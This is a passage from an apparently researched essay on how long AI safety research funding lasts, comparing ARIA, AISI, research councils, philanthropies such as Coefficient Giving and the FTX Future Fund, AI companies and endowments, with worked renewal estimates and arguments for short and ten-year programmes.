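Ministers can also redirect institutes that these councils fund. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, began in 2015 with a broad remit that included health and the environment. In 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to concentrate on defence and security instead. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* describes the turmoil that followed, including the chief executive's resignation. Kyle's government had already been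 in office for a year, so the change did not need an election.

### Private money

Philanthropic money can disappear faster than an agency's, even though philanthropists do not face elections. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid for the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to support work on AI safety and other long-term problems. By September it had committed about $160 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX's administrators later tried to recover money from some grant recipients.

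Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a much longer record. It has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. In July 2026 it announced $160 million for Resolution, about twice Safeguarded AI's budget. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this its biggest grant for technical AI safety. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

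That is a lot of money, but Resolution starts with only one funder. Even in global health, where Coefficient Giving has worked for many years, its largest recent pledge, a total of $4.5 billion over three years, runs only to 2028 (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

More philanthropic money may come from the AI companies. Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and a foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that non-profits are already preparing to grow. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if both companies sell shares to the public.

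Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on what those companies are worth. A fall in AI share prices could make several donors cut their grants in the same year. A team with three such donors would have less secure funding than it seemed, as would a team with two British public funders.

AI companies also do a great deal of safety research themselves. Olson reports that Anthropic will keep this work in-house and use its new fund for other purposes. Company researchers have access to the most advanced models, which some experiments need, but their managers can reassign them at any time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a four-year effort on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The following May it dissolved the team working on this, after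 both team leaders left.

Irving once thought that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside such companies, but he changed his mind at AISI. He argues that company teams tend to choose from a narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink and partly because they naturally do the work that needs their special access. Resolution adds that researchers who find only obstacles can speak more loudly about them from outside.

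An endowed institute could fund a decade of research without seeking another grant, but it would need a lot of capital. If an institute can safely spend 4 per cent of its endowment a year, Safeguarded AI's £59 million would provide about £2.4 million a year indefinitely. The programme is spending that money at an average of about £17 million a year. An endowed institute also needs a host that will let it use the money. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute was not endowed, but it had already attracted large donations when its faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. It closed in 2024, after 19 years.

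| Funder | How far ahead it commits | How support is likely to end |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Three to five years per programme | The programme changes direction or has no successor |
| AISI | One grant at a time | No further round opens |
| Research councils | Usually three to five years | A panel rejects the next proposal |
| Large philanthropic funder | About three years in its biggest recent pledge | The donor loses money or changes priorities |
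| AI company | No binding commitment | Managers move the staff or computers to other work |
| Endowed institute | Indefinitely | Its host or trustees change course |

### Ways to make support last longer

Matt Clifford advised against depending on a single funder, even a secure one, partly because of his experience as a venture capitalist. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee he had learned "the hard way" that a project's first funder naturally becomes its next one too, and that this is usually a bad sign if it continues for years. He also said that ARIA was not trying to do basic research, and that only a narrow range of what Britain should fund was suited to ARIA.

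If no second funder comes forward, ARIA cannot tell from that alone whether the work is weak or simply has no customer.

An agency could do more to arrange the next stage itself. Its programme director could bring in another funder a year or two before the award ends, agree what results that funder needs to see, and pay for a short overlap. Timaeus, one of the groups with an exploratory grant from ARIA, came close to such a handover when several of its researchers helped to found Resolution. There is no sign that ARIA planned this, and much of the new organisation will be in California, but a large private funder now pays for part of a line of research that ARIA had supported.

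Research is more likely to continue if teams can move between funders. Leaving aside the risk of abolition, suppose a project needs two renewals, and two independent funders each have a 50 per cent chance of renewing it each time. If each funder supports its own team, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one team wins both renewals. If one team can apply to both funders each time, it has a 75 per cent chance at each renewal and a 56 per cent chance of winning both.

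Pooling money does not protect researchers in the same way. The Alignment Project lists 16 backers, including ARIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and two foreign governments' AI safety institutes. But applicants had only one competition to enter, and when no second round opened, they had no separate schemes from each backer to apply to instead. Backers that want to protect researchers should keep some money outside the pool, or agree in advance who will run the next round if the main organiser stops.

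Longer awards are a simpler remedy. Two five-year awards need only one renewal, which raises the chance of ten years' support in the worked estimate from 18 to 37 per cent. An agency could also commit all ten years' money at the start. But a team that costs £2 million a year would tie up £20 million, enough to start three such teams on three-year awards, and the agency would find it harder to stop a project that was going badly. The Energy Department's cancellations in 2025 also showed that a government can end awards after it has committed the money. Placing the money in an independent trust would be safer, though the Treasury generally discourages paying out public money before anyone needs it.

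As a compromise, Coefficient Giving promised Resolution a base of $108 million and made another $52 million conditional on successful hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. A public agency could similarly guarantee funding for a small core team for ten years and review the rest of its budget every two or three years.

Overlapping the terms of programme directors is cheaper still. Ammann ran Safeguarded AI alongside David Dalrymple before she replaced him, and ARIA then planned to hire a new technical specialist to support her. An overlap like this keeps knowledge of the research inside the agency. At ARPA-E, a change of director made no measurable difference to existing projects, so an overlap probably matters most when a new director is deciding what to fund next.

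Publishing outputs openly limits the damage if all of this fails. Safeguarded AI is releasing its tools as free software, and Ammann expects their most important uses to come after the programme ends. A later team could use the code, the proofs and the failed attempts without the agency's permission, though it would find it harder to recover the knowledge of researchers who had moved to other jobs.

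### The case for short, replaceable programmes

Much AI safety research does not need ten years of support, although all these remedies are based on the assumption that such support is a good thing. A test for dangerous abilities in this year's models may be out of date next year, and a team that looks for ways around a safeguard can report within weeks.

A ten-year plan could also keep paying for the wrong work. A binding commitment would have stopped ARIA from cancelling Safeguarded AI's £18 million machine-learning award when AI progress made it poor value. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, told MPs that at the frontier of research, parts of any programme's thesis would probably be out of date after three to five years. AI safety may change faster than most of the fields he had in mind.

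Resolution goes further, arguing that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may arrive within a few years, and it plans around the next two or three. On that view, a result in 2036 could be useless. AI may also shorten the research. Resolution points out that coding agents have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025, and that AI models have begun to settle open mathematical problems, including a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. If AI cuts a ten-year problem to three years, researchers need a large computing budget now more than a promise of salaries in 2035.

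Low renewal rates may even be a sign of good judgement. Suppose an agency funds 100 lines of research, of which 25 deserve support for the full ten years. If it renews only those 25, and faces the same 3 per cent annual risk of abolition, about 18 of them should last the decade. That is the same 18 per cent survival rate as in the worked estimate, even though every renewal decision was correct. If the agency had tossed a coin at each renewal, 18 per cent would also last, but they would include fewer than five of the 25 good ones. Researchers should therefore worry less about how often an agency refuses renewal than about whether it has good reasons.

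### The case for ten years of support

Some problems take a long time to solve because they require new concepts. The researchers behind seL4, the secure operating system core, finished their first full proof in 2009, and fifteen years later DARPA was still paying to make such proofs practical for ordinary engineers. Public-key cryptography was first published in 1976 and took about two decades to reach everyday use on the web. RESI, a new non-profit institute with founders from cryptography and other fields, wants similar breakthroughs in AI safety, starting with exact definitions of what "safe" should mean. It also believes there is only a limited time to achieve them, so researchers who think a problem is deep may still want to solve it in less than ten years.

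AI may not speed up this kind of work as much as it speeds up experiments. Resolution is betting heavily on automation but is not confident that it will work in time. It points out that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse at this than the best human researchers. When a project depends on such judgement, some of an AI system's mistakes will be very hard to catch. Faster research could then make experienced people more valuable, because they would be needed to decide which of many plausible results to trust.

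Other delays have little to do with thinking speed. A doctoral student takes about four years to train, and may then need several more years before leading a team. A study of how people's reliance on AI changes over five years takes five years. Power companies and regulators will want to watch a new safety method in use before they depend on it.

Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, or whether it will. If funders support only two-year projects and superintelligence takes 15 years, they will have missed the chance to develop deeper theory. If they support only ten-year projects and it arrives in three, most of the work will be unfinished when people need it. Funding a mixture of short and long projects guards against both mistakes. The long ones need not take most of the money, because theorists cost much less than large computing experiments.

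An AI safety funder could promise a group ten years of salaries and let it rewrite its research plan every year as AI improves. Scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did well with long support and the freedom to change direction. ARPA-style agencies are badly suited to this arrangement because they give that freedom to programme directors, who leave after a few years.
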